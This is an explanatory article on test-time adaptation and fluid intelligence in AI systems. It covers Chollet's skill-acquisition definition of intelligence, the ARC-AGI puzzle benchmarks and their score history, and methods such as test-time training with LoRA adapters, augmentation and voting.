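# Test-time adaptation and fluid intelligence in AI systems, compared with scaling pre-trained knowledge

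## Fluid intelligence, stored skill and what it means to adapt at test time

Test-time adaptation is any change that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes to its own state in response to a new task after its main training has ended. "Test time" is the machine-learning term for the period when a trained system is in use. A system may adapt by adjusting the numbers inside its neural network, keeping notes on what it has tried, or writing a short program that captures the rule behind a puzzle. The older practice, still common, is to freeze the system after training and rely on what it has learned.

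The computer scientist François Chollet argues that adaptation of this kind is the source of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that more stored knowledge cannot replace it. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of visual puzzles designed to measure this ability. It is now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. For five years AI systems struggled with the puzzles, most of which people find manageable, but that gap has largely closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the best competition entry scored 91.25% on the private tasks of the test's second version, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third version with a special adapter. Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from learning during the test and how much from earlier training on similar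 puzzles.

### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence in 1943, and later developed it with a former student, John Horn. Fluid intelligence is reasoning that depends very little on schooling or culture. Crystallised intelligence is the use of knowledge and procedures a person has already learned, which a vocabulary test measures. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in an array of shapes and picks the piece that completes it.

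Horn gave an example of a problem that people can solve with either stored skill or fluid intelligence. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra can write x for the number of one-legged patients. The remaining 100 − x patients have two legs, and half of them wear two shoes, so they wear 100 − x shoes in all. The total is x + (100 − x), or 100. A child who has never seen algebra might instead notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, since half wear two and half wear none, and conclude that 100 patients wear 100 shoes.

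An answer alone does not show whether fluid intelligence or stored skill produced it. This is a much bigger problem when testing machines than when testing people, because a system trained on millions of puzzles may be recalling a method that a person would have to invent.

Psychologists distinguish fluid from crystallised ability in people partly because the two age differently. Fluid ability peaks in the late twenties, while crystallised ability holds fairly steady until about 65. Nobody has shown that the abilities of machines divide the same way, so the terms apply to AI by analogy.

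### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) set out to define intelligence so that machines could be compared with each other and with people. Skill at a particular task is an inadequate measure because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, developers can give a system as much skill as they like with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. A program may play chess better than any human and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the definition has four parts.

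The first is the scope of tasks. Intelligence is always relative to some range of things to be learned, and a system that learns board games efficiently may be very poor at learning languages. The second is priors, or what the system knows about a task before meeting it. The third is experience, the relevant new information it takes in while learning. The fourth is generalisation difficulty, or how far the test departs from what the system has practised. For example, a driver who takes the test on the street where they learned faces almost no generalisation difficulty.

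Chollet's formula combines these in a fraction, averaged over the tasks in scope. Stripped of its weightings, it is:

intelligence = (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version measures the quantities with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty, for example, is the share of a task's solution that the shortest program fitting the training examples does not explain. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

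An example with invented numbers shows how the fraction works. Suppose systems A and B each solve 60% of a set of unseen puzzles, after A practised on 1,000 puzzles and B on 400,000. The larger figure is realistic, since *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) mentions a published dataset of 400,000 extra ARC-like tasks. Count each practice puzzle as one unit of experience, give both systems priors worth 100 units, and set the generalisation difficulty at 0.5. A's intelligence is then 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.00027, and B's is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 400,100, or about 0.00000075. By this measure A is about 364 times as intelligent as B, although a leaderboard would list them as equals.

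That sum is too crude in two ways. Experience means new information, so if most of B's 400,000 puzzles repeat one another, B has had much less than 400,000 puzzles' worth of experience, which narrows the gap. But B's practice also makes the test puzzles more likely to resemble something B has seen, which lowers the generalisation difficulty for B and widens the gap again.

In this scheme, a modern AI system's training data counts as experience if we measure from a blank network, and as part of the priors if we measure from the moment a new task arrives. Either way, the training data relevant to the task is included in the denominator, so a high score after extensive preparation counts for less than the same score after a little.

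*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) gives a simpler form of Chollet's definition of intelligence, dividing the speed of skill acquisition by the experience, knowledge and structural priors required. It notes that researchers can quantify those terms in different ways. The choice matters because Chollet's exact quantities cannot be calculated in practice, since no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given object. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker does not believe that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. The definition still seems to identify something worth measuring, whether or not it covers everything people mean by intelligence.

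### The ARC puzzles

Since nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, Chollet designed a test that holds some of its terms roughly fixed. ARC tasks draw only on what psychologists, following Elizabeth Spelke, call core knowledge. This includes knowing that objects persist and hold together, knowing that some things pursue goals, counting small numbers, and understanding elementary geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. Children have these ideas by about age four, so people start from similar priors. Each task also follows its own rule and comes with only a few examples, so the test-taker gets little experience with it.

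Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format. A task consists of demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs for which the test-taker must construct the output. The median task has three demonstration pairs. Grids measure at most 30 cells by 30, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and a language model typically receives as digits. The test-taker has two attempts at each test input. (In 2019 the rules allowed three.)

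In the first demonstration of an invented task, the input is a black grid with a single red cell in the top left corner. Lower down, the grid has two blue shapes, a line of three cells on the left and a line of two cells on the right. The output is the same grid with the line of three turned red. Several rules fit so far. The shape that changes colour could always be the one on the left, the longest one or the one with the most cells. The new colour could always be red.

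In the second demonstration, the corner cell is green, with a line of two cells on the left and a line of four on the right. In the output, the line of four has turned green. So the left-hand shape isn't always the one that changes, and the new colour comes from the corner. The third demonstration has a yellow corner, a line of three blue cells and a square block of four. The block turns yellow even though the line is longer, so the shape that changes is the one with more cells.

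The test input has an orange corner cell, a line of five blue cells, and a two-by-three block of six. The correct output is the same grid with the block recolored orange. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

The only outside knowledge this puzzle requires is how to count and the idea that touching cells of one colour form an object. But the solver also has to come up with candidate rules and drop the ones that fail, and no one could have told the solver in advance which rule was right.

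The test has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) tests whether a solver can infer a rule from a few examples. Most of its tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but tests whether a solver can combine several interacting rules, apply a rule step by step, or work out what a symbol means from the task itself. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the static grids with small turn-based games and tests whether a player can discover the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions.

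The evaluation tasks are "easy for humans" in the sense that some ordinary people can solve each one without special training, though a typical person would not necessarily get full marks. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept a task for evaluation only if at least two of them could solve it. Participants took 2.7 minutes per task on average, and about two thirds of their attempts at individual test grids succeeded.

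A score on any version of ARC-AGI means little unless the reader knows which set of tasks it came from. Public tasks are online, where developers can study them and train on them. Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but the organisers have sent them to commercial models during testing, so the companies running those models could in principle have kept them. Private tasks are for competition entries that run without an internet connection. ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, half for training and half for evaluation, plus 100 semi-private and 100 private ones. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Most tasks in the third version are hidden. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, made the public games easier than the hidden ones and excludes public-game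 scores from its official leaderboard.

Even a private test set can leak. Four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the hidden tasks, because an entrant could change a program, resubmit it and see whether the score rose.

Keeping the test set hidden stops developers from training a system on the test tasks, but they can still train it on hundreds of thousands of similar ones. The test therefore limits the system's experience within a task but not its preparation beforehand.

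### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most systems that now do well on ARC are language models or closely related models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software measures how far the prediction was from the actual token. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would have reduced the error, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next passage. Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training, and uses a very large body of text, often with images and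 code as well. It produces a base model, which answers directly. Developers usually train the base model further. If they reward it for correct answers until it writes a long chain of thought before answering, the result is a reasoning model.

During inference, the everyday use of a model after training, the weights are ordinarily frozen, meaning that requests do not change them. Besides its weights, the model relies on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's question, any attached documents and the words the model has produced so far. A frozen model can learn a task from examples in that window, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The window empties when the session ends, so the next session starts from the same place as the last unless other software has saved a record.

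Scaling means increasing the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. It was the main way to improve models for years. The ARC Prize Foundation dates its dominance from 2019 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues say base models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. In Chollet's terms, a larger model trained on more text starts each new task with more priors. He holds that this increases skill but leaves the efficiency of learning roughly unchanged.

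### Where a system keeps what it learns about a task

Chollet and colleagues divide test-time adaptation by method, into search (through chains of thought or programs) and gradient descent. Dividing it by where the system keeps the change makes it easier to see what the system has learned and how long it will last. The puzzle with the coloured corner can serve as the example.

One way to adapt is to change the weights. In test-time training, the software trains the pre-trained network further by gradient descent on the three demonstration pairs, typically along with altered copies of them, such as rotated or recoloured grids. The adjusted network then predicts the output for the orange puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe the effect as a different variant of the base model for each task. If the method works, the variant's predictions follow the rule that the shape with the most cells takes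 the corner's colour, but no sentence or line of code inside it states that rule. The software usually discards the variant afterwards and begins the next puzzle from the original weights.

A model can also adapt within its context window, without changing its weights. A reasoning model might write down that the left-hand shape changes colour, check this against the second demonstration, find that it fails, and try again. The failed guess stays in the window and influences everything the model writes next. In a long game the window fills up, and results then depend a good deal on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees and what it can store. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and compact it when it grew long. In one game, no frontier model on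 the official leaderboard had solved any level after the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the settings on and its weights unchanged. ARC Prize now has a standard harness that lets a model select notes to carry forward. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with this harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A system can also put what it has learned into an explicit program. For the coloured-corner puzzle, this would be a few lines of code that find the blue shapes, count their cells and repaint the largest. The advantage over notes is that a computer can run the program on the three demonstration inputs and compare the results with the correct outputs cell by cell. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write the game's mechanism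 as code, test the code against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves, again without changing the model's weights.

These three categories overlap. Chollet and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought is itself a kind of program in ordinary language, and a model that writes code has to hold the code in its context window while working on it. Some methods fit none of the three well. Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane, for example, search a network's internal representation space for a point that stands for the task's rule, without changing the weights or any readable text.

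In computer vision, "test-time adaptation" has an older and narrower meaning. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly on blurred, noisy or snow-covered ones, and vision researchers found that they could recover some of the lost accuracy by adjusting a small part of the classifier to the incoming images, without using labels. The classifier still sorts pictures into the categories it learned in training, whereas a solver of ARC tasks has to work out what the task is.

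The other idea is test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering. The two are related, since adapting always takes some computation and the systems that adapt best have often been expensive to run, and the ARC Prize Foundation uses the terms interchangeably. But a system can use computation without learning. If a model answers the same question a hundred separate times and the software returns the most common answer, accuracy may improve, but each attempt starts from the same state and benefits from none of the others. Conversely, a one-line note that a certain button opens a door takes almost no computation and can change the rest of a game. The amount of computation used can also be a poor guide to what a task required. On one ARC-AGI-1 task that Chollet and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning to find the solution, while Gemini 3 Deep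 Think, a version built to reason at greater length, used 138,000.

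## The argument that more stored knowledge does not give fluid intelligence

Chollet's case for adaptation begins by defining intelligence as the ability to handle situations one has not prepared for, as distinct from skill at handling familiar ones. In a 2025 talk, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building new roads. In this analogy, pre-training a larger model on more text gives it more roads but not the ability to build them.

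Chollet ties the contrast to two founders of AI research. Marvin Minsky wanted machines to do tasks that people already do, which makes efficiency and economic value the measure of success. John McCarthy defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without preparation, and Chollet sides with him. A model that learned all its patterns from existing code and now writes a company's routine software counts as progress by Minsky's standard but not by McCarthy's.

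### The argument in steps

Chollet and colleagues make the argument in their report on the 2024 ARC competition, and *ARC-AGI-3* repeats much of it. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A frozen model applies a function that training has fixed. It handles a new situation by relating it to situations in its training data.
2. That function does not cover truly new tasks.
3. So a system that solves a truly new task must recombine what it knows into something new when it meets the task.
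4. More pre-training widens the function's coverage but leaves it fixed, so scaling adds skill without adding fluid intelligence.

Step 1 is true, but a fixed function can still give right answers to inputs nobody has seen before. A sorting program, for example, never changes but can sort any list. A frozen language model receives the demonstration pairs as part of its input, so one fixed function could in principle turn the examples and the test grid into the correct output for many different rules. In-context learning is the obvious candidate for how it might do this. Whether a model actually does it depends on the function that training produces.

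Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. In pattern recognition, a system judges things alike by their measurable features, and deep learning is good at this. In rule-based abstraction, a system finds a structure that two situations share even though they look different, as programmers and mathematicians do. He thinks deep learning models often falter at the second kind, and gives sorting a list as one example. If he is right, pre-training will seldom produce a general ability to find rules. This conclusion is an empirical claim about training, and it does not follow from the weights being frozen.

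The phrase "truly new" in step 2 is ambiguous. Each ARC task has its own rule, so it is new in the sense that no earlier task was quite like it, but it may still be close enough to what a model has learned for the model to solve it. If "truly new" instead means "not covered by training", step 2 is true by definition, and the open question is which ARC tasks are truly new. Answering that requires a measure of coverage that does not depend on whether the model solved the task. Otherwise, every success would be taken as evidence that the task was covered and every failure as evidence that it was new, so no score could count against the argument.

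The ARC Prize Foundation makes a partial concession here. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate ARC-like tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the results, repeating this until it has millions of tasks. Such training could cover the domain so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt at test time, and the foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test. If so, stored knowledge can replace adaptation wherever developers can sample the domain densely enough. Step 4 then becomes the practical claim that nobody can prepare a system for everything, which is plausible and important but weaker than the claim that scaling adds no ability to handle new tasks.

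Step 3 alone also does not establish the need for test-time adaptation. Each layer of a neural network works on the output of the one before, so a single pass through a frozen network might combine several things it learned separately. Chollet and colleagues attribute no recombination to frozen models. They describe test-time training as a shallow recombination of the vast number of specialised functions in a model's weights, and program search as a deep recombination of a few generic operations. Testing is needed to find out how much a frozen model can combine in one pass.

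### Scores from 2019 to early 2025

For five years the test results supported Chollet's argument. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. The winner, a brute-force search through combinations of simple operations, scored 20%. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when prompted directly. By 2024 base models had grown more than 10,000-fold, but GPT-4o scored only 9% on the public tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones. GPT-4.5 was much larger still and scored only about 10%, according to The Decoder.

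There is little reason to expect each tenfold increase in scale to add the same number of points to ARC scores, because ARC scoring is all or nothing. If a model gets each cell of a 100-cell grid right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it produces a perfect grid 0.97^100, or about 5%, of the time. At 99% accuracy per cell, the figure is 37%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how low scores can conceal steady improvement. This makes it unreliable to draw a straight line from GPT-3's 0% to GPT-4o's 9% on the public tasks, which would reach 85% only after scale had grown by an unachievable factor of about 10^38. The record up to early 2025 shows that scaling was a very poor way to raise ARC scores, but it does not show that scaling taught the models nothing relevant.

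Chollet and colleagues put most weight on a different comparison, between systems that adapt at test time and systems that don't. They state that no static transduction system, meaning one that predicts the output grid directly without adapting, scored above 11%, while the best systems with test-time training scored 53.5% and 55.5% on the private tasks. However, their own leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks with direct prompting, so the 11% either refers to a different set of tasks or is slightly wrong. A larger problem is that MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, had first trained its model on the public evaluation tasks and on synthetic data, whereas Claude and GPT-4o received only a prompt. Some of the 40-point gap is therefore due to preparation for ARC.

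Scores rose sharply in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public training tasks. Chollet counts the chain of thought of such a model as a form of test-time adaptation, so o3 is not a counterexample to his argument, but the argument then applies only to models that answer directly.

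### Recent models with reasoning switched off

*ARC-AGI-3* states that the latest base models, as of March 2026, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. This is consistent with ARC Prize's mid-2025 listings of 5.5% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

The most informative test since then is in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026). Moghe and Chin ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public evaluation tasks with its thinking mode off and its weights unchanged. The model solved 15.5% of the tasks when it answered in one shot and 30% when it first reasoned in a structured format. They then built a harness in which several copies of the model looked for patterns and another copy wrote a program and tested it on the demonstration pairs. This raised the score to 57.5%. Letting the program-writing copy request a new search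 for patterns when its idea failed raised it to 67.25%.

| Model answering directly | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 0% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | Chollet and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | – | ARC Prize |
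| Grok 3 | 5.5% | – | ARC Prize |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking off | – | 15.5% | Moghe and Chin |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower in one shot than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024 on the same public tasks, though the prompts differed. That supports the March 2026 statement. The rise from 15.5% to 67.25% is also good evidence for Chollet's wider point, because the model's stored knowledge did not change. That knowledge still matters, since the harness depends on a model that can already describe patterns and write Python. DeepSeek also gave V3.2 a good deal of reinforcement learning after pre-training, some of it aimed at reasoning, so even the one-shot score does not reflect pre-training alone.

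Switching off a model's thinking mode may not stop it from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the text that six models wrote before their final answers. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on these questions and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. ARC answers are also open-ended, because the solver has to build a grid rather than pick from a list. Scores with thinking off may therefore overstate what a model can do in one step.

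OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also tested without a separate reasoning phase, on the semi-private games of the third version of the test. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with ARC Prize's standard harness, about twice its score at the "low" setting. It scored 96.7% with the adapter that preserves the model's state between requests. But the model could carry notes from turn to turn, so these runs still involved plenty of adaptation.

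This evidence doesn't show how the best models of late 2026 would do on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer in one step. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each, with no separate scores for runs without reasoning. The March 2026 statement holds for the models in the table, but it is still a guess for newer ones.

### Did the models fail to reason, or fail to see?

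A rival explanation for the low scores is that the models could not see the puzzles properly. When a language model reads a grid 30 cells wide as rows of digits, each cell is about 30 digits away from the one directly below it, so a vertical line that a person sees at a glance is scattered through the text. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that people also find ARC puzzles far harder in this form.

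Their own experiments used pictures and models that accept images. Normally, a model saw the whole puzzle and answered. In the two-stage version, it first described each picture separately in words, so that no description could reveal the rule connecting them, and then solved the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a simplified set of ARC puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.05% to 20.13%. On ACRE, a test of causal reasoning about which objects switch on a panel, LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

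Wang and colleagues also read through the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception. That figure probably overstates the role of perception, because they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. A model that misread a grid and would also have missed the rule counts only as a perception failure. Their Mini-ARC sample of 50 puzzles suggests this happened often. With the descriptions, perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13 and correct answers only from 6 to 13. So fixing a perception error led to a correct answer only about half the time, and otherwise exposed a reasoning error. Writing descriptions also gives a model more text to work from before it answers, which may help for reasons unrelated to perception.

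In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built a solver that treats each grid as an image. They placed the grid on a larger canvas, at a random position and scale, and cut the canvas into patches of two by two cells. A vision transformer, a standard network for image recognition, received each patch with its row and column, so it did not have to infer the layout from a string. It then predicted the colour of every cell in the output. They trained the network only on ARC data, about 400,000 demonstration pairs, most of them computer-generated variations on the 400 public training tasks.

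With 18 million parameters, or adjustable weights, the network solved 54.5% of the public evaluation tasks. Combining it with a second type of image network raised the score to 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% reported for an average person. Chollet's figure of over 95% for humans is closer to what the best solvers achieve. The same paper lists a score of 15.8% for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The features that helped the network treat grids as images accounted for 27.7 of its 54.5 points. This is strong evidence that scores depend heavily on how a system takes in the grid, and that language models' low scores never measured their reasoning alone.

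This does not show that the models could reason all along. Moghe and Chin presented the grids in the same way in every condition, and the score still more than quadrupled, so the digits already contained the information the model needed. Defenders of the perception view can fairly reply that the pattern-finding agents spent much of their effort working out what was in the grids, but that would mean a system can improve its perception at test time, which is hardly an argument against adaptation. Better vision also helped much less on harder puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, where tasks often combine several rules, Hu and colleagues' solver scored 8.3%, or 11.1% for the combined version.

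That solver also depends on adaptation. The network learns about a new task only through test-time training, which takes about 70 seconds. It never receives the task's demonstration pairs as input alongside the test grid. An earlier vision transformer for ARC, which Hu and colleagues discuss, could fit individual training tasks but solved no unseen ones. When Hu and colleagues skipped the training on other ARC tasks and used only test-time training, their network still solved 26.4% of the evaluation tasks, a little under half its full score.

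## Test-time training: updating the weights on a task's own examples

Hu and colleagues' image network can learn about a new puzzle only through test-time training. A language model can also learn from the demonstration pairs in its context window, but training it on those same few pairs often raises its score considerably.

The idea is older than language models. In 1992, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik proposed local learning, in which a system adjusts to the data near each test case instead of using one fit for all cases. Vision researchers such as Yu Sun later adapted image classifiers at test time without labels. ARC tasks suit the method better because each includes a few examples with correct answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) showed how to use these examples effectively.

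### How the method works

The method starts from a pre-trained language model that its developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on many ARC-like puzzles. The model can handle the puzzle format and output a grid, but it has not been trained on the puzzle it is now given.

The software first turns the demonstration pairs into practice tasks with known answers. It holds out one pair, gives the model the others as demonstrations, and has it predict the held-out output. In the coloured-corner puzzle, the blue shape with the most cells takes the colour of the corner. Suppose the software holds out the third pair, where a square block of four cells changes colour and a longer line of three cells does not. In the other two pairs, the shape that changes is both the longest and the one with the most cells, so the model may well colour the line. The software compares this prediction with the real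 output and adjusts the weights to make the correct grid more likely. It holds out each pair in turn, so all three affect the weights.

Three practice tasks are very few to train on, so the software multiplies them:

- Each practice task has two demonstrations left, which can come in either order. That makes 3 × 2 = 6.
- A grid has eight versions under rotation and reflection, counting the original. That makes 6 × 8 = 48.
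- If the software uses the original colours and four random colour swaps, that makes 48 × 5 = 240.

Akyürek and colleagues capped the number of practice tasks at 250 per puzzle. The software has to apply the same rotation, reflection or colour swap to every grid in a practice task. If a puzzle's rule is that shapes fall to the bottom, rotating only some of the pairs would make shapes fall in different directions within the same practice task.

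Updating all of a model's billions of weights for each puzzle would be slow and take a lot of memory. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, called an adapter. Most of a network's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the network uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 64, B is 4,096 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only about 524,000 weights, or 3% as many.

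Training adjusts the adapter to reduce a quantity called the loss. Take a practice task with demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and a held-out pair (x\*, y\*). The version of the loss that worked best for Akyürek and colleagues was:

loss = − log p(y\* | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x\*) − Σ log p(yₖ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ), summing over k = 2 to n

Here p is the probability that the model, with its current adapter, gives to the correct grid. If the model gives the held-out output a probability of 2%, the first term is 3.9, and if training raises that to 60%, the term falls to 0.5. The sum applies the same penalty to each demonstration output, which the model predicts from the earlier demonstrations. It starts at the second demonstration because the model needs at least one example to infer the rule. Gradient descent then reduces the total loss over the practice tasks.

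The model then receives the real puzzle, with all three demonstration pairs and the test input. It answers several rotated or reflected versions of the puzzle, and the software returns each answer to the original orientation. The software then holds a two-stage vote, picking the three most common answers under each transformation and then the two most common among those, since ARC allows two attempts. It discards the adapter and starts the next puzzle with a fresh one.

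### What each step contributes

Akyürek and colleagues tested the steps separately on a small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They used 80 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, 20 from each of four difficulty levels.

| Version of the method | Tasks solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the demonstration outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
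| Training on single pairs, with no other demonstrations in view | 18 |
| No rotations, reflections or colour swaps | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper prints some of these figures as percentages. But it also equates a drop of 11 tasks with 38%, which works only if the full method solved 29 tasks.)

The transformations mattered most, but the result for single pairs is perhaps more interesting. In that version the model trains on turning one input into one output, so the adapter has to store the puzzle's rule. In the full method the model trains on working out the rule from the other demonstrations, and those demonstrations are in its context again when it answers the real question. The full method's 11 extra tasks suggest that much of the benefit comes from making the model better at reading this puzzle's examples. Test-time training and in-context learning therefore work together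 here.

The researchers also used these 80 tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may have slightly inflated the full method's score. A gap of three tasks, like the one for the loss on demonstration outputs, could easily be due to chance. The larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance or the choice of settings.

On all 400 public tasks, the score of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that rise may come from the voting, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced along with the training. They then applied their method to the fine-tuned model from BARC, a system by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues, and it scored 53.0%. The same model had scored 39.3% with BARC's own form of test-time training, so the details of the procedure make a big difference. The best combination added a program-writing model and scored 61.9%, close to the average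 for people. Akyürek and colleagues report that their ensemble scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, and suggest that those tasks differ more from the training data.

The researchers also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, using ten worked examples for each task. Text cannot be rotated like a grid, so they could create more practice tasks only by shuffling the examples. They also did no preparatory fine-tuning. Llama 3.1, again with eight billion parameters, scored 50.5% when it only read the examples and 57.8% after test-time training. Training on single examples gave 51.5%, barely better than no training. The gain of 7.3 points is much smaller than on ARC, but it is good evidence that the method does not depend on the peculiarities of coloured grids.

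### From MindsAI to the 2026 competition

Competitors were using test-time training on ARC before Akyürek and colleagues wrote about it. Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, applied it to the private tasks in 2023. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. MindsAI had the top score but did not publish its solution, so first prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%.

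The ARChitects also trained a language model on each task's demonstrations, but they replaced voting with a search. As the model generates a grid, the software follows every sequence of tokens whose total probability stays above a cut-off, which yields a handful of complete grids. It then uses the model to compute the probability of each candidate under several rotations and reflections, and prefers the grids that are likely in all of them, because a grid that is likely in only one orientation is probably wrong.

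This design also won in 2025 on the harder ARC-AGI-2. NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, competing as NVARC, scored 24.03% with a four-billion-parameter model. ARC Prize lists the ARChitects second with 16.5% and MindsAI third with 12.6%, so teams associated with test-time training took the top three places. By then the ARChitects had moved to a diffusion model, which fills in a masked grid and can revise its earlier predictions.

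*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes NVARC's system. Its developers cut the vocabulary of Qwen3-4B, an open Chinese model, to 16 tokens, enough for the ten colours and some punctuation. They fine-tuned it on 3.26 million samples made from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. For each new task, the system trains a fresh adapter of rank 256 on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, made by combining the eight rotations and reflections with 16 colour swaps. It then searches for answers in 16 versions of each test input and keeps any grid whose probability stays above 0.2. It ranks grids higher if they appear in many of the searches and if the model assigns them high probability in eight further versions.

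NVARC cost $0.20 a task to run. The best verified commercial model at the time scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). NVARC therefore achieved about two thirds of that score for a tenth of the price, though the $0.20 excludes the cost of preparing the model.

It is hard to tell how much of NVARC's score comes from the weight updates. In four runs on the semi-private tasks, Nguyen and Trinh got a mean of 28.96% from the released model. When they froze its weights, the score fell to 10.42%, but that run also dropped the search and used another model to choose some of the answers. A cleaner comparison used only 30 synthetic puzzles, of which the model solved two without test-time training and six with it. On 18 test inputs from real public tasks, it solved two without the training and three with it. These results suggest that test-time training helps, but the samples are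 too small for firm conclusions.

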